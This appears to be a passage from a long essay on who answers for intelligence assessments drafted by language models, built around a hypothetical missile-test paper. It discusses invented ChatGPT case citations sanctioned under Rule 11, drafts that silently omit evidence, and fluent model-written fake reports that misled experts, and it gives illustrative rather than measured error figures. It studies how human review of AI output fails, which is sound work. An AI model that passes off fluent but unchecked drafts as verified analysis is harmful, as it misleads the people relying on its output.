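Finally, the analyst may simply approve a paper that the model drafted. She reads it, finds it reasonable and sends it to her reviewer. She can promise to answer for it, and the agency can discipline her if it fails, but she can't tell the adviser anything that isn't already in the text. She is arguably worse placed than the process owner, who couldn't explain the judgment either but at least knew the system's error rate.

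| How the paper came about | What she knows | What she controls | Whose reasons | Can she defend it without the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model polishes her text | All the evidence | Everything, if she compares versions | Hers | Yes |
| Model drafts from her outline | All the evidence | The judgment and the main points | Hers, apart from some connecting arguments | Yes, once she has tested those arguments |
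| Model drafts from the sources, she edits | The cited reports | The wording, and the judgment if she reopens it | Mostly the draft's | Only if she returns to the sources and reaches her own estimate |
| Model drafts, she approves | The draft | Acceptance or rejection | The draft's | No |

Whether an analyst owns a judgment depends on whether she reached an estimate of her own, which is much easier before she has seen the model's. The share of the words that the model wrote is a poor guide. It may have written nearly all of the outlined paper and perhaps half of the edited one, yet she owns the judgment in the first and may not own it in the second. The CIA's deputy director said in April that AI would "help draft key judgments", which could describe any of the four cases.

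### What the draft settles before anyone edits it

An analyst who can change anything in a model's draft may still have less control over the judgment than she seems to. Pfaff, a researcher at the US National Intelligence University, argues this in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's journal. In Pfaff's account, generative AI "becomes a co-author of analytic reasoning" by affecting how an analyst frames a problem and which options she constructs, much as a human colleague might, well before anyone reaches a conclusion. Pfaff thinks the analyst, who used to make sense of the evidence herself, is turning into an "arbiter of synthetic cognition".

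The model may frame the Karsovia paper entirely as a question about the president's intentions, because the human source talks about what the president wants. The draft would then weigh how badly the president needs the trade deal. An editor can improve that discussion considerably without asking whether the general who runs the missile force might test without permission.

The draft also already includes alternatives, which ICD 203 requires a product to analyse. It has a decent paragraph on what happens if the talks end early, and the editor can see that the paragraph is there and makes sense. She is less likely to think of an alternative the draft omits, such as a satellite launch on a similar rocket, which would give Karsovia's engineers much of the data they want from a missile test.

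If the analyst checks every source the draft cites, she has read only three of the forty reports the model had. If the model dropped a report of fuel stored underground, as in the earlier example, that report is among the other thirty-seven. A wrong sentence is at least on the page for her to question. To notice an omission, she has to think through the problem afresh, while a well-written draft makes it seem that somebody already has.

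A colleague's draft also frames the problem, but Pfaff argues that a model can influence an analyst's reasoning again and again, with a consistency and on a scale that no colleague could match, and may push analysts towards the most common interpretation. Two human drafters on neighbouring desks would probably frame Karsovia differently from each other. Pfaff's article reports no measurements, but experiments in other fields find that people accept too much of what machines draft for them. She also claims that AI cannot think, based partly on the answers language models give when asked. That is poor evidence, but her main point doesn't depend on the claim. A better model might well influence its editor more, because the editor would have fewer reasons to doubt it.

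Pfaff recommends that agencies separate AI contributions from human ones and describe the prompts that produced them. A reviewer could see from the prompts whether the analyst had supplied a judgment or asked for one. Marking the model's text would be less informative, because an analyst could rewrite every sentence of the Karsovia draft and still keep the model's framing, alternatives and choice of evidence.

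The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* describes a related loss that predates AI. The hypotheses an analyst considered and the source biases she weighed "do not travel with the document". The adviser could telephone the analyst to ask about them, but if a model wrote the paper, there may be no one to ask. The article is optimistic that AI tools can help analysts record each step of their work, making the record more valuable than the finished paper. Such a record would preserve discussions that are now lost, like the two-minute argument over "very unlikely". The analyst would still have to read the record and agree with its reasons before they became hers.

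### Signing for drafts that other people wrote

Policymakers delegate to the intelligence profession, Martin argues, because they can't observe foreign governments for themselves. The analyst with forty reports on her screen, by contrast, could have read them herself, and she or her agency decided that the time was better spent elsewhere. That may be the right decision, but she can't tell the adviser that nobody could have read the reports.

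Agencies have also long relied on junior analysts to draft papers that their seniors answer for. This works partly because the senior can question the junior about the draft. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) points out that a manager can ask a subordinate whether he sees why something matters, and can correct his understanding in conversation. A subordinate has also absorbed, through training and experience, much that nobody wrote down. The paper argues that none of this is reliably available with an AI agent.

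A senior analyst can ask a model why it wrote "unlikely" and get a reason, often a good one. But the junior analyst's reason comes from someone who read the reports, settled on the judgment and will have to bear its consequences. The senior analyst can be accountable for a judgment that her junior owns. If a model replaces the junior, nobody owns the judgment unless she does. Pfaff worries that AI will also reduce the back-and-forth with mentors through which juniors learn to judge evidence. If so, fewer future senior analysts will be able to own the judgments a model drafts.

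American judges often sign opinions that their law clerks drafted. At its best, this practice resembles the outlined Karsovia paper, because the judge has read the arguments and decided who wins before the clerk starts writing. The opinion also gives its reasons publicly, so the losing side can challenge them on appeal.

Lawyers who sign court filings have the most explicit rule. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, quoted in Richmond (2025), requires at least one attorney to sign every filing in the attorney's own name. The court must strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly corrects the omission. By presenting a paper, the attorney certifies that, to the best of the attorney's knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments have a proper basis. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court treated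 the signature as so personal that it allowed sanctions only against the individual who signed, even if that person signed explicitly for a firm. The rule has since changed, and firms now usually share the penalty, but the signer still has the same personal duty.

In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas applied the rule to five lawyers who had signed two briefs in a patent case. One of them, who had more than thirty years' experience, had asked ChatGPT for supporting case law and did not check the results. The main brief cited a case that didn't exist and attributed invented quotations to several real cases. Nobody else on the team knew about the ChatGPT searches, and the lawyer offered to take "full and sole responsibility".

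The court found that all five lawyers had broken Rule 11, because each had a "nondelegable duty" to make a reasonable inquiry before signing. Two senior lawyers, including the lead counsel, had never looked at the briefs. The local counsel had read both in full on the day they were due, but noticed nothing odd and checked no citations. The fifth, a junior associate, had drafted other parts of one brief and made minor edits to his senior co-counsel's work, but nobody had told him to review its substance.

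The court held that he too had broken the rule, but did not sanction him further because his superiors had put him in "an untenable position". It fined the other four a total of $12,000, according to Mealey's *Judge Hits Lawyers With $12,000 In Sanctions For AI Errors* (2026). Reuters' *Kansas judge fines attorneys over AI-generated court brief* (2026) reports individual fines of between $1,000 and $5,000.

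Under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a brief takes responsibility for it and certifies having checked it, even if someone else wrote it. A lawyer who signs without checking therefore breaks the rule, whatever the brief contains. ICD 505 makes personnel accountable for analysis they derive with AI but sets no comparable duty to check it. An agency that wanted one could borrow the Kansas court's question almost unchanged and ask whether a reasonable analyst would have released the paper after making the same checks.

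The comparison has limits. The local counsel could have discovered the invented case by searching a legal database, but no database shows whether a missile test is "unlikely". A lawyer may sign an argument she expects to lose, as long as the law gives it some support, whereas an analyst should believe her judgment. Overstock's lawyers, who had good reason to look for mistakes, found the false citations, and the judge learned of the problem only months later. No opposing counsel reads the Karsovia paper, so if the analyst skips the check, someone else is less likely to do it.

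The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, says that journals should not list chatbots as authors because a chatbot cannot be responsible for the accuracy and integrity of the work. A human author must have contributed substantially to the research or its interpretation, helped to draft the paper or revised it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for it. The analyst who merely approves the Karsovia draft would meet the last two requirements but not the first two.

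Scientists in other fields now often attach a statement about their use of AI to their papers. Faas and colleagues state that they used ChatGPT and Grammarly to check grammar and spelling, then reviewed the text and "take full responsibility" for it. That is easy to believe when the tools only polished the wording. A reader would learn much less from the same statement if a model had drafted the paper from the data.

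### The argument that nobody can fairly answer

Some philosophers would say that the analyst's promise to answer for the judgment is empty, no matter how carefully she checks it. Matthias's argument, which gave the "responsibility gap" its name, is roughly as follows.

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it.
2. The makers of a learning machine can't predict its particular outputs or inspect what it has learned.
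3. In a growing number of cases, the people who operate it can't supervise it either, because it has better information than they do, works too fast, or would cost too much to supervise.
4. Society will not give such machines up.
5. So nobody can fairly answer for some of what they do.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns from the traffic in a tall building and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could reply that it had built the learning process correctly and could not have foreseen that wait. Matthias also anticipates the process owner's defence that 97 percent of lifts run close to their best performance, but he thinks this does not answer who is responsible for this lift.

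The second premise needs some adjustment for language models because many of them, unlike the lifts, don't keep learning while people use them. But their suppliers still can't predict whether a model will write "unlikely" or "very unlikely" for Karsovia, so the premise holds well enough.

The argument's third premise fits this case badly. Matthias discusses a program that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images, and considers the "trivial solution" of having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He rejects this solution because the program was meant for places with no expert, such as remote rural areas. The Karsovia desk has an expert, who has access to the same reports as the model and knows at least one relevant fact that the model lacks.

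But Matthias also mentions cost. If managers introduce the model to save time and give the analyst twenty minutes per draft, she can't properly supervise it. The resulting responsibility gap comes from the time limit and has little to do with how neural networks learn. The managers chose that limit, so it seems fair to ask them about it.

The fourth premise is also too strong for intelligence work, because an agency can use models for some tasks and not others. It can let a model sort incoming reports and polish prose while requiring analysts to form the key judgments themselves.

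One can also reject the first premise, at least in part. Baum and colleagues defend "strict moral answerability", the view that a person who sets an AI system to work must answer for what it does even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. They have in mind AI agents that carry out long series of actions, where approving every step would defeat the purpose. In the Karsovia case, whoever decided that the model should draft straight from the sources could have insisted on an outline, and so would owe the adviser an answer for that choice.

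This usefully separates answering from blame, since somebody can owe an explanation without deserving punishment. It deals with the accountability half of the problem. But the resulting explanation covers the agency's precautions and would not tell the adviser why a test is "unlikely".

### The argument that the wrong person will answer

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the nearest human in a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. If Elish is right, naming an analyst of record may only decide in advance who will be blamed when the model fails.

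She first argues that automation spreads control among many people, most of them far from the accident. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators made a partial meltdown worse by shutting off emergency pumps. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and another reading misled them. Plant managers had chosen to keep the plant running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. In the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but those on that aircraft had not yet been replaced.

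People don't assign blame according to who had control. Headlines after both accidents focused on human error by the operators and pilots. Elish finds the same tendency in formal rules. American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flight the software controls. For certification purposes, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. So when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

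The analyst could end up in this position. ICD 505 holds personnel accountable in terms nearly as broad as the pilot rule. If the tool's new version loses the fuel report, the analyst's name is on the record, but the manager who installed that version may not be named. She had also checked every citation, so an inquiry could easily conclude that the tool had performed as approved and that she should have noticed the omission.

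But Elish doesn't think this happens in every automated system, and she accepts that holding humans accountable is reasonable, since machines can't be. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The technicians escaped blame. They had no way of knowing about the malfunction except from patients who felt pain, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had already placed the fault with the manufacturer. The Kansas ruling on the patent briefs is also mildly encouraging, because the court examined what each of the five lawyers had done and had the power to do, and it imposed no further penalty on the junior associate.

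An analyst can also have days to check a judgment, if her managers allow it, whereas the Air France crew had four minutes and twenty seconds between the sensors freezing and the crash. It was unfair to blame the pilots for everything, but it is fair to make an analyst answer for the word "unlikely" when she has the time, sources and authority to change it. If she has only a finished draft and a deadline, Elish's objection is correct and a signature makes things worse.

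Elish also notes that the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft where pilots mainly monitor the systems. One journalist who wrote about the crash suggested that lost skill was a main reason they failed to correct a simple stall. An analyst who approves model drafts for three years may likewise keep her formal authority over every judgment but slowly lose the ability to use it. By then, extra time with the Karsovia reports might not help her much. To treat her fairly, an agency would have to make sure she regularly wrote some assessments herself.

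The analyst would also have to be free not to sign. The Kansas court observed that the two lawyers who never read the briefs could have avoided breaking the rule simply by not signing. If an analyst hasn't had time to reach her own estimate, her manager has to be willing to send the adviser the paper late, or to disclose that no analyst vouches for its key judgment.

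## Which errors supervisory review can catch

If the analyst signs the Karsovia paper without forming her own estimate, her supervisor is the next person who could notice. The supervisor has a short, well-written paper, its citations, and perhaps ten minutes with the analyst. How much these help depends on the kind of error in the draft.

### Who reads the draft, and against what

Petersen (2005), in *Making the Analytic Review Process Work*, recommended three levels of review for CIA papers, based on more than thirty years of experience. The first reviewer is almost always the analyst's own supervisor, who usually knows the subject better than any later reviewer. The supervisor checks the draft against the reports behind it and the office's earlier papers, and corrects the language. Petersen thinks the supervisor and the analyst are almost entirely accountable for wrong facts, misdescribed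 sources and loose summaries of the evidence, because higher-level reviewers are unlikely to catch these errors. As an example of a factual error, he recalls a paper from early in his career that mentioned the border area between China and Thailand, which do not share a border.

The second reviewer manages a group that covers related subjects and knows less about Karsovia but more about the adviser. He can compare the paper with what his group is writing about the trade talks, and Petersen wants him to ask most of the "what if" questions. The third is an office director or someone on a senior officer's staff, who reads as an intelligent generalist. This reader mainly compares the paper with what its audience knows and worries about, and may ask a simple question that no expert would think of.

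Petersen distinguishes editing from review. An editor checks the text against rules of language and format, and sometimes against the tradecraft standards. According to Bishop (2024), in *Benchmarking Best Practices*, editors at NGA, the satellite imagery agency, developed a checklist for tagging each edit with the ICD 203 standard it served. They hoped analysts would accept an edit more readily if it cited a recognised standard. An editor with such a checklist can spot a missing confidence level without knowing the subject of the report.

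Agencies don't appear to publish how long reviewers spend on a paper, and Petersen asks only that they finish quickly. But in his scheme, the first supervisor is the last person who routinely compares the paper with its sources. If she doesn't have time to do this carefully, the two later approvals won't replace that check.

### Sorting errors by what it takes to find them

| Where the error shows | Example in the Karsovia paper | What a reviewer needs | Who is likely to find it |
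|---|---|---|---|
| On the page | The key judgment has no likelihood, or doesn't follow from the evidence given | The draft and the standards | Any reviewer, or the editor |
| Against the cited sources | The president "has ruled out" testing, where the source reported that he "has put off" testing | The cited reports, and time to open them | The first-line supervisor |
| Only in the research | The draft omits the report of fuel stored underground, or nobody has thought of a satellite launch | Knowledge of the uncited reports, or a fresh look at the problem | An analyst who did the research, or a supervisor who used to cover Karsovia |

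Errors of the middle kind can be very small. In Petersen's example, a source reports that a country is trying to acquire a technology, and the analyst writes that the country has acquired it. She may believe that the attempt succeeded, and may be right, but she has to present that as her own judgment. An invented report is also an error of this kind, but it is easier to catch because the supervisor won't find the report when she looks for it.

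Omissions are harder to catch because every sentence in the draft can be true. One example is the human-written assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election, which President Obama had requested from the intelligence agencies. The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025), ordered by CIA Director John Ratcliffe, found that the main authors had less than a week to draft a document that would ordinarily take months. They had less than two days to coordinate it formally, and officers had to carry paper copies between buildings. The CIA concluded that the haste had probably led reviewers to focus on precise wording and sourcing rather than larger changes to the argument. One of the lead authors was surprised by how little the reviewers changed.

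The US intelligence community's 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the presidential election cited 173 intelligence reports and 74 open sources, and the CIA found much of its tradecraft strong. But its authors cited the part of one credible report that supported two of their judgments and omitted information that conflicted with a third judgment, that Vladimir Putin "aspired" to help Donald Trump win. They also left out a small body of reporting that suggested Putin was more ambivalent. A reviewer could have checked the citation, found it accurate and missed the omission. Catching it required reading the rest of the report with the third judgment in mind, and some of the managers best able to do this were not cleared to see the relevant sections.

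Review did catch some problems, but they weren't always corrected. NSA analysts and a few others objected that the evidence for "aspired" was too thin for high confidence, and the NSA eventually settled on moderate confidence. They also raised the possibility of a different judgment, but the assessment never explored one. The two leaders of the CIA's Russia centre objected to using a dossier of unsubstantiated claims, but the agency heads still included a summary of it as an annex, with a reference in the main text.

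This review warrants some caution because Ratcliffe is a Trump appointee and the judgment was about help for Trump. The Senate Intelligence Committee had earlier examined the same assessment and found no significant tradecraft problems, despite the short deadline. The disagreement is limited, since the CIA mostly faulted a single judgment, but two groups with the finished text and plenty of time still reached different verdicts on its tradecraft.

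### What a human drafter gave away

When a colleague wrote the draft, muddled writing could show a supervisor where to ask questions. An analyst who hadn't worked out how trade talks affected a missile test, for example, would often write a muddled paragraph about them. No published study seems to measure how much supervisors rely on this, but anyone who has marked essays will recognize it. In Petersen's experience, analysts also use "suggests" or "indicates" to introduce a pet theory that has some evidence behind it but not compelling evidence, so the reviewer should ask what else the same facts might indicate. A model uses those verbs because they are common in its training text, so in its drafts they are a poorer guide to where the doubts lie.

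Questioning the analyst is less useful for finding weak arguments when a model drafted the paper. If she wrote it herself and hesitates only when the supervisor asks about fuel, the argument about fuel probably needs work. If a model wrote it, she may hesitate over anything she hasn't researched, so the supervisor learns how well she prepared but not which part of the argument is weak. The supervisor can question the model instead, but it may produce equally fluent defenses of the weak and strong parts.

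Petersen also writes that a paper needn't list every interpretation of the evidence, because reviewers should presume that the analyst considered the others first. That presumption is reasonable when the analyst has spent a week with the forty reports, but not when she has only edited a model's draft. In that case the supervisor has to ask her which other interpretations she considered. If she can't name any, the supervisor has learned that the draft needs that work.

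In *When Is Analysis Sufficient?* (2007), Zelik, Patterson and Woods tested what supervisors can infer from a report alone. They gave nine professional intelligence analysts two short reports on imports of liquefied natural gas, supposedly by two junior analysts, and asked whether either was ready for a policymaker. The participants then saw records of the work behind each report and judged again. According to the records, one junior analyst had read 26 documents, weighed five hypotheses and consulted others six times, while the other had read seven documents, weighed three hypotheses and consulted someone once.

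Seeing the records influenced how rigorous the participants thought the analysis was. They tended to look at similar cues in the reports but interpret them differently. The experiment had only nine participants and used two cases designed to differ, so it can't show how often a supervisor misjudges a real paper. But it suggests that a finished report leaves out things an experienced reviewer would want to know.

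A supervisor would have to read those records differently if a model had done the work. A junior analyst who opened 26 documents had probably thought about most of them. A model can process 26 documents, or 2,600, in very little time, and the supervisor can't tell from the count whether any person considered what the documents meant.

Rojas, in a paper for the US Air Force's Air University, distinguishes between the rigour of an analytic process and the rigour readers perceive from cues in the finished product. Models can improve the cues without improving the process. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024) describes experiments in which language models lacked deep analytical reasoning but still wrote good reports from a given set of evidence. OpenAI's o1 already did much better in early tests, and today's models reason far better than the ones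 in those experiments. But a supervisor still can't judge a draft's reasoning by the quality of its prose, because well-reasoned and badly reasoned drafts will both be well written.

Edmondson attributes this kind of problem to unintended "selection effects", in which the papers that get through are those that are quick and easy to read. He wants analysts to make their choice of posture explicit. For the Karsovia paper, the analyst could do this simply by telling her supervisor whether "unlikely" is her own estimate or one she accepted from the model.

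### Why a third reviewer may not help

To illustrate the effect of errors that no reviewer can see, suppose a year's drafts contain 100 errors, and three reviewers each independently catch 60 percent of the errors that reach them. On average, the first leaves 40 errors, the second leaves 16, and the third leaves 6.4.

Now suppose that 20 of the 100 errors are omissions that no reviewer can see, and that each reviewer catches 75 percent of the other 80. Each reviewer working alone would still catch 60 errors. But the three together would miss all 20 omissions and 1.25 of the visible errors, so about 21 would escape. A fourth reviewer would cut the number of escaped errors from 6.4 to 2.6 in the first case but would barely change it in this one.

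An agency that tested its reviewers separately would find the same 60 percent catch rate in both cases. The difference appears only when they work in sequence, with the third reviewer finding about ten errors in the first case and about four in the second. The agency could easily conclude from the smaller number that the drafts were nearly free of errors.

A human drafter used to help supervisors find omissions. If questioning her revealed half of the 20 omissions, about 11 errors would escape review instead of 21. The real proportions are unknown, and they surely differ between a one-paragraph update and a long estimate.

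The calculation also assumes that each reviewer works as hard as they would alone, but the second may relax because the first has approved the paper. Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis directorate in the 1980s, dealt with this by sending rejected drafts back to the managers who had approved them. In an account that Sheen reposted in *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, the CIA veteran Jack Davis says the whole review chain became more rigorous as a result. Gates's method gave managers a strong reason to read drafts more carefully, but it would do much less to catch an omission that they couldn't have found that way.

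### Twice as many drafts

Models also let analysts produce drafts faster, but supervisors have no more time to review them. To continue with invented numbers, a supervisor with eight hours for eight drafts has an hour for each. If her analysts start producing 16, she has half an hour for each. If checking a claim against its source takes ten minutes and she does nothing else, she can make three checks per draft instead of six. Three checks would just cover the reports that the Karsovia paper cites, leaving her no time for the other 37 reports or for talking to the analyst.

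Suppose a supervisor can check 48 claims a day, and each draft makes twelve sourced claims, one of which is wrong. If she reviews eight drafts a day, she can check six randomly chosen claims in each, which gives her an even chance of finding the wrong one. She finds about four wrong claims a day and misses about four. If she reviews sixteen drafts, she can check only three claims in each, and her chance of finding the wrong one falls to one in four. She still finds about four wrong claims a day, but now misses about twelve.

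Good supervisors check the claims that look doubtful, so each check is more likely to find an error than a random check. They judge which claims look doubtful partly by how the analyst wrote them. When drafts are uniformly fluent, supervisors lose that clue, and their checking may be closer to random than they realise.

According to a June 2026 article in The Cipher Brief, an analyst may now get machine-generated correlations in seconds, then wait hours or days for coordination, source validation or approval. The article calls for agencies to redesign these steps without abandoning rigour. Some of the waiting is surely waste, such as when a paper sits in a queue over a weekend. But a manager who looks only at the total delay can't distinguish time in the queue from the half hour a supervisor spent reading the sources.

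### How far reviewers agree about quality

Agencies also grade their papers after release under ICD 203, and ODNI separately scores a sample of each agency's products on a four-point scale for each standard. Research on this grading gives some idea of how consistently people apply the standards. Bishop writes that rigour has steadily improved by ODNI's scores, though the article he cites dates from 2011.

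The scores mean little if two graders would score the same paper differently. Van Gelder (2019) noted in *The ODNI Rating Scale* that nobody had published research on whether graders agreed before 2017, when his own group began to study it. Fifteen people with experience of marking essays graded 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using a lightly adapted version of the official scale. The researchers measured agreement as a reliability score from 0 to 1, where below 0.40 is poor and above 0.75 is excellent. Reliability was 0.37 for a single grader, 0.61 for the average of three, and 0.90 for the average of all 15.

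These graders had only a few hours' training and did not work in intelligence. Experienced officials might agree with each other more, though real papers are harder to grade. In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018) were more hopeful, arguing that evaluations based on ICD 203 are at least fairly reliable and that training may substantially improve both agreement between graders and the match with experts' judgments.

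The reliability of three graders doesn't show that a chain of three reviewers would be equally reliable, because the graders worked separately and the researchers averaged their scores. In a review chain, the second reviewer gets a paper that the first has already corrected and approved. The experiment also used self-contained problems, so it didn't test whether anyone could notice a missing report in a large file.

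Some graders complained that the scale encouraged box-ticking. One said a report could score very well for a clear message without addressing the question at all. This matters more once a model writes the draft, because agencies can easily instruct it to include a paragraph on alternatives and a sentence on source quality. If they do, their scores will probably rise, whether or not the judgments improve.

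Consistent graders may also consistently prefer the wrong paper. *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* (2023), by Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, tested this by showing people pairs of written arguments and asking which was better reasoned. Experts chose the argument that supported the more accurate answer 74.4 percent of the time and novices 62.2 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Expertise helped a good deal, but experts still chose the other argument about a quarter of the time. They also had two arguments to compare, while the supervisor normally has one Karsovia paper.

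### What a model could catch

There is a fairly strong case for using models to catch errors that people make because they are tired, hurried or new to the desk. Petersen worries that caveats disappear over the years as analysts and reviewers change, which he thinks happened with Iraq. A model can compare the Karsovia draft with every earlier paper on Karsovia's missiles and list the caveats that have been dropped. It can also check every citation against its source and flag mismatches, so that the supervisor spends her ten-minute checks on real problems. It might have flagged the conflicting passage in the 2016 assessment if somebody had given it the whole report and asked it to look for conflicts.

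The CIA plans to use AI tools to compare drafts with the tradecraft standards, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April. If the tools did this well, an editor would no longer have to look for missing statements of likelihood, and the first supervisor could use the time to ask what the analyst had left out.

Published evidence on automated checks comes mostly from neighbouring fields. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) describes a system for security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computer networks for attacks. A model judges the analysts' reports against checklists that reflect what practitioners look for. For the detailed part of the evaluation, the model receives only the report, a checklist and a guideline for breaking the checklist into smaller questions, so it can find a missing explanation but not an alert that the analyst ignored. The researchers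 also caution that general-purpose models may judge differently from people who know the field.

*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) surveys research on AI in investigations that use public information. It describes a system in which a model checks its own draft for political balance and factual consistency, which measurably improved reports on topics prone to bias. In another study it covers, models produced structured drafts for simpler tasks, but none wrote acceptable reports when asked to work out who was behind a complex attack. The survey criticizes most research in the field for equating drafting a report with producing verified intelligence.

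Automated measures of quality also have weaknesses. In the 2024 experiments on reasoning over many documents, standard scores for comparing texts were unusually high across different datasets because intelligence reports share so much vocabulary. *Measuring Quality of General Reasoning*, by Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, explains that systems that grade reasoning usually learn from texts that people have already graded. Such a system could consistently repeat its graders' mistakes.

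Whether a model reduces the number of errors that escape review therefore depends mostly on how it affects omissions. In the earlier example of 100 errors, 80 were visible and 20 were omissions. Suppose a model removes 60 of the visible errors. If its drafts also leave out more evidence, so that omissions rise from 20 to 30, the total number of errors halves but about 30 escape instead of 21. If the model instead makes good use of all forty reports and omissions fall to 10, only about 10 errors escape. Reviewers have the same 20 visible errors to find in both cases, so the supervisor can't tell from the drafts whether the model has increased or reduced omissions.

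## Experiments on people checking machine-written drafts

The catch rates in the last section were illustrations, because nobody seems to have published real ones for intelligence papers. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, the July 2026 survey of AI in investigations that use public information, covers 74 studies, none of which measured whether people made better or faster decisions with AI-assisted intelligence. Fourteen dealt mainly with collecting information, twelve with analysing it, and only four with human review. Researchers often proposed that a person should check an AI agent's output, but no study of an agent tested whether that person caught any errors. The survey's researchers chose the studies by hand, so they may have missed a relevant experiment, and agencies may have run others in secret.

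In the ideal experiment, researchers would give supervisors model-written drafts with known errors, including a few omitted reports, allow them the time they normally have, and count the errors they missed. A few experiments with analysts and officer cadets cover parts of this design. Most of the other evidence comes from medicine and finance, where outsiders can see the results.

### Analysts and cadets

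For *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment much like ordinary intelligence work. Their 30 participants had to brief a military commander on the April 2017 poison gas attack at Khan Shaykhun in Syria, as things stood a few days afterwards. Everyone had the same 50 news articles. About a third were useful, a third mentioned the attack only in passing, and a third were irrelevant even though they contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas". The control group had no AI, while the other group had a tool, based largely on a language model, that answered questions with references, summarised articles and highlighted names and places.

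Under time pressure, the group with the tool produced better assessments. Its probability estimates were also closer to those of experts, which is encouraging because the deputy national security adviser wants a probability estimate from the Karsovia paper. But the participants answered in their own words and had to cite a source for each answer, so they weren't checking a finished draft. They used the tool roughly as an analyst would if she got through her forty reports faster with it and then chose "unlikely" herself. The sample was also small, at thirty people, and one of the four researchers worked for an AI company. The researchers see limits to using AI on ambiguous and contradictory information, which is the kind of evidence available on Karsovia.

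*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 32 analysts employed by the US government could tell real photographs from AI-generated images. Each analyst judged 40 images before a half-hour lesson and 40 after it, with no time limit. About half of the images were AI-generated. The analysts were right 72 percent of the time before the lesson and about 9 percentage points more often after it, with a plausible range of 3 to 15 points for the gain.

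Most of the improvement was on the real photographs, which the analysts recognised about 14 points more often after the lesson, so they had been rejecting a fair number of them before it. A supervisor can make the same mistake with a draft by querying sound sentences, which takes time she could have spent on bad ones. Studies that count only missed errors don't measure this lost time.

The analysts had an easier job than a reviewer in two respects. They knew they were looking for fakes, and about half the pictures were fake. The signs were also in the picture, such as a badly formed hand or a shadow that fell the wrong way. The Karsovia draft left out the report of underground fuel, and nothing in its text shows that the report is missing.

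Fake text may be harder to spot. The July 2026 survey describes an experiment in which ten professional threat hunters, who look for intruders in computer networks, judged whether reports about cyber threats were true. Some reports were genuine, and others were fakes that a language model had generated to be convincing. The threat hunters were as likely to accept a fake as a genuine report, and they labelled most of the fakes true. Ten people are too few to establish how often experts accept fakes, and a deliberate fake is a harsher test than an unintended error. But fluent professional language was enough to mislead experts reading in their own field.

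The largest of these experiments with military participants is more favourable to human checking. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to compare the wings and tail with a guide. They gave an answer, saw advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under from nine countries who had attended university and done the same task in 2022.

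In the easier rounds, where the guide was enough to settle the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public did so in 9.0 percent. These percentages are low partly because they are shares of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. Counting only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as knowledge of AI, the researchers estimate that the cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent. The cadets were more willing to change their answer if the adviser had been through extensive testing, but whether the adviser was a machine or a person made no significant difference to them.

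The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and cites this as evidence that people discount good advice more than they accept bad advice. The figure is doubtful because only about half of the advice was correct, so 45 percent of all trials would mean that people almost never followed correct advice. More likely, the count includes rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer, leaving nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, about 524 rounds should have included AI advice of any kind, which is close to the 516 the paper counts.

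The result on wrong advice is more solid, but it depends on the design. Every cadet committed to an answer before the machine gave one, as an analyst does when she chooses a likelihood before the model drafts anything. An analyst who starts from the model's draft has no first answer to defend. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77 percent in practice rounds against 52 percent for the public. With only two possible answers, many of the public were probably guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the two groups had also done the task three years apart. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment couldn't show what people miss when the machine fails to raise an alert, which is the nearest equivalent to an omitted report.

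The public sample came from an earlier experiment with 9,000 adults, so the two studies are not independent. In that experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), people with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If the same is true of drafting tools, an agency should perhaps worry more about analysts in their first months with a tool than about colleagues who still distrust it.

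### Doctors correcting drafts

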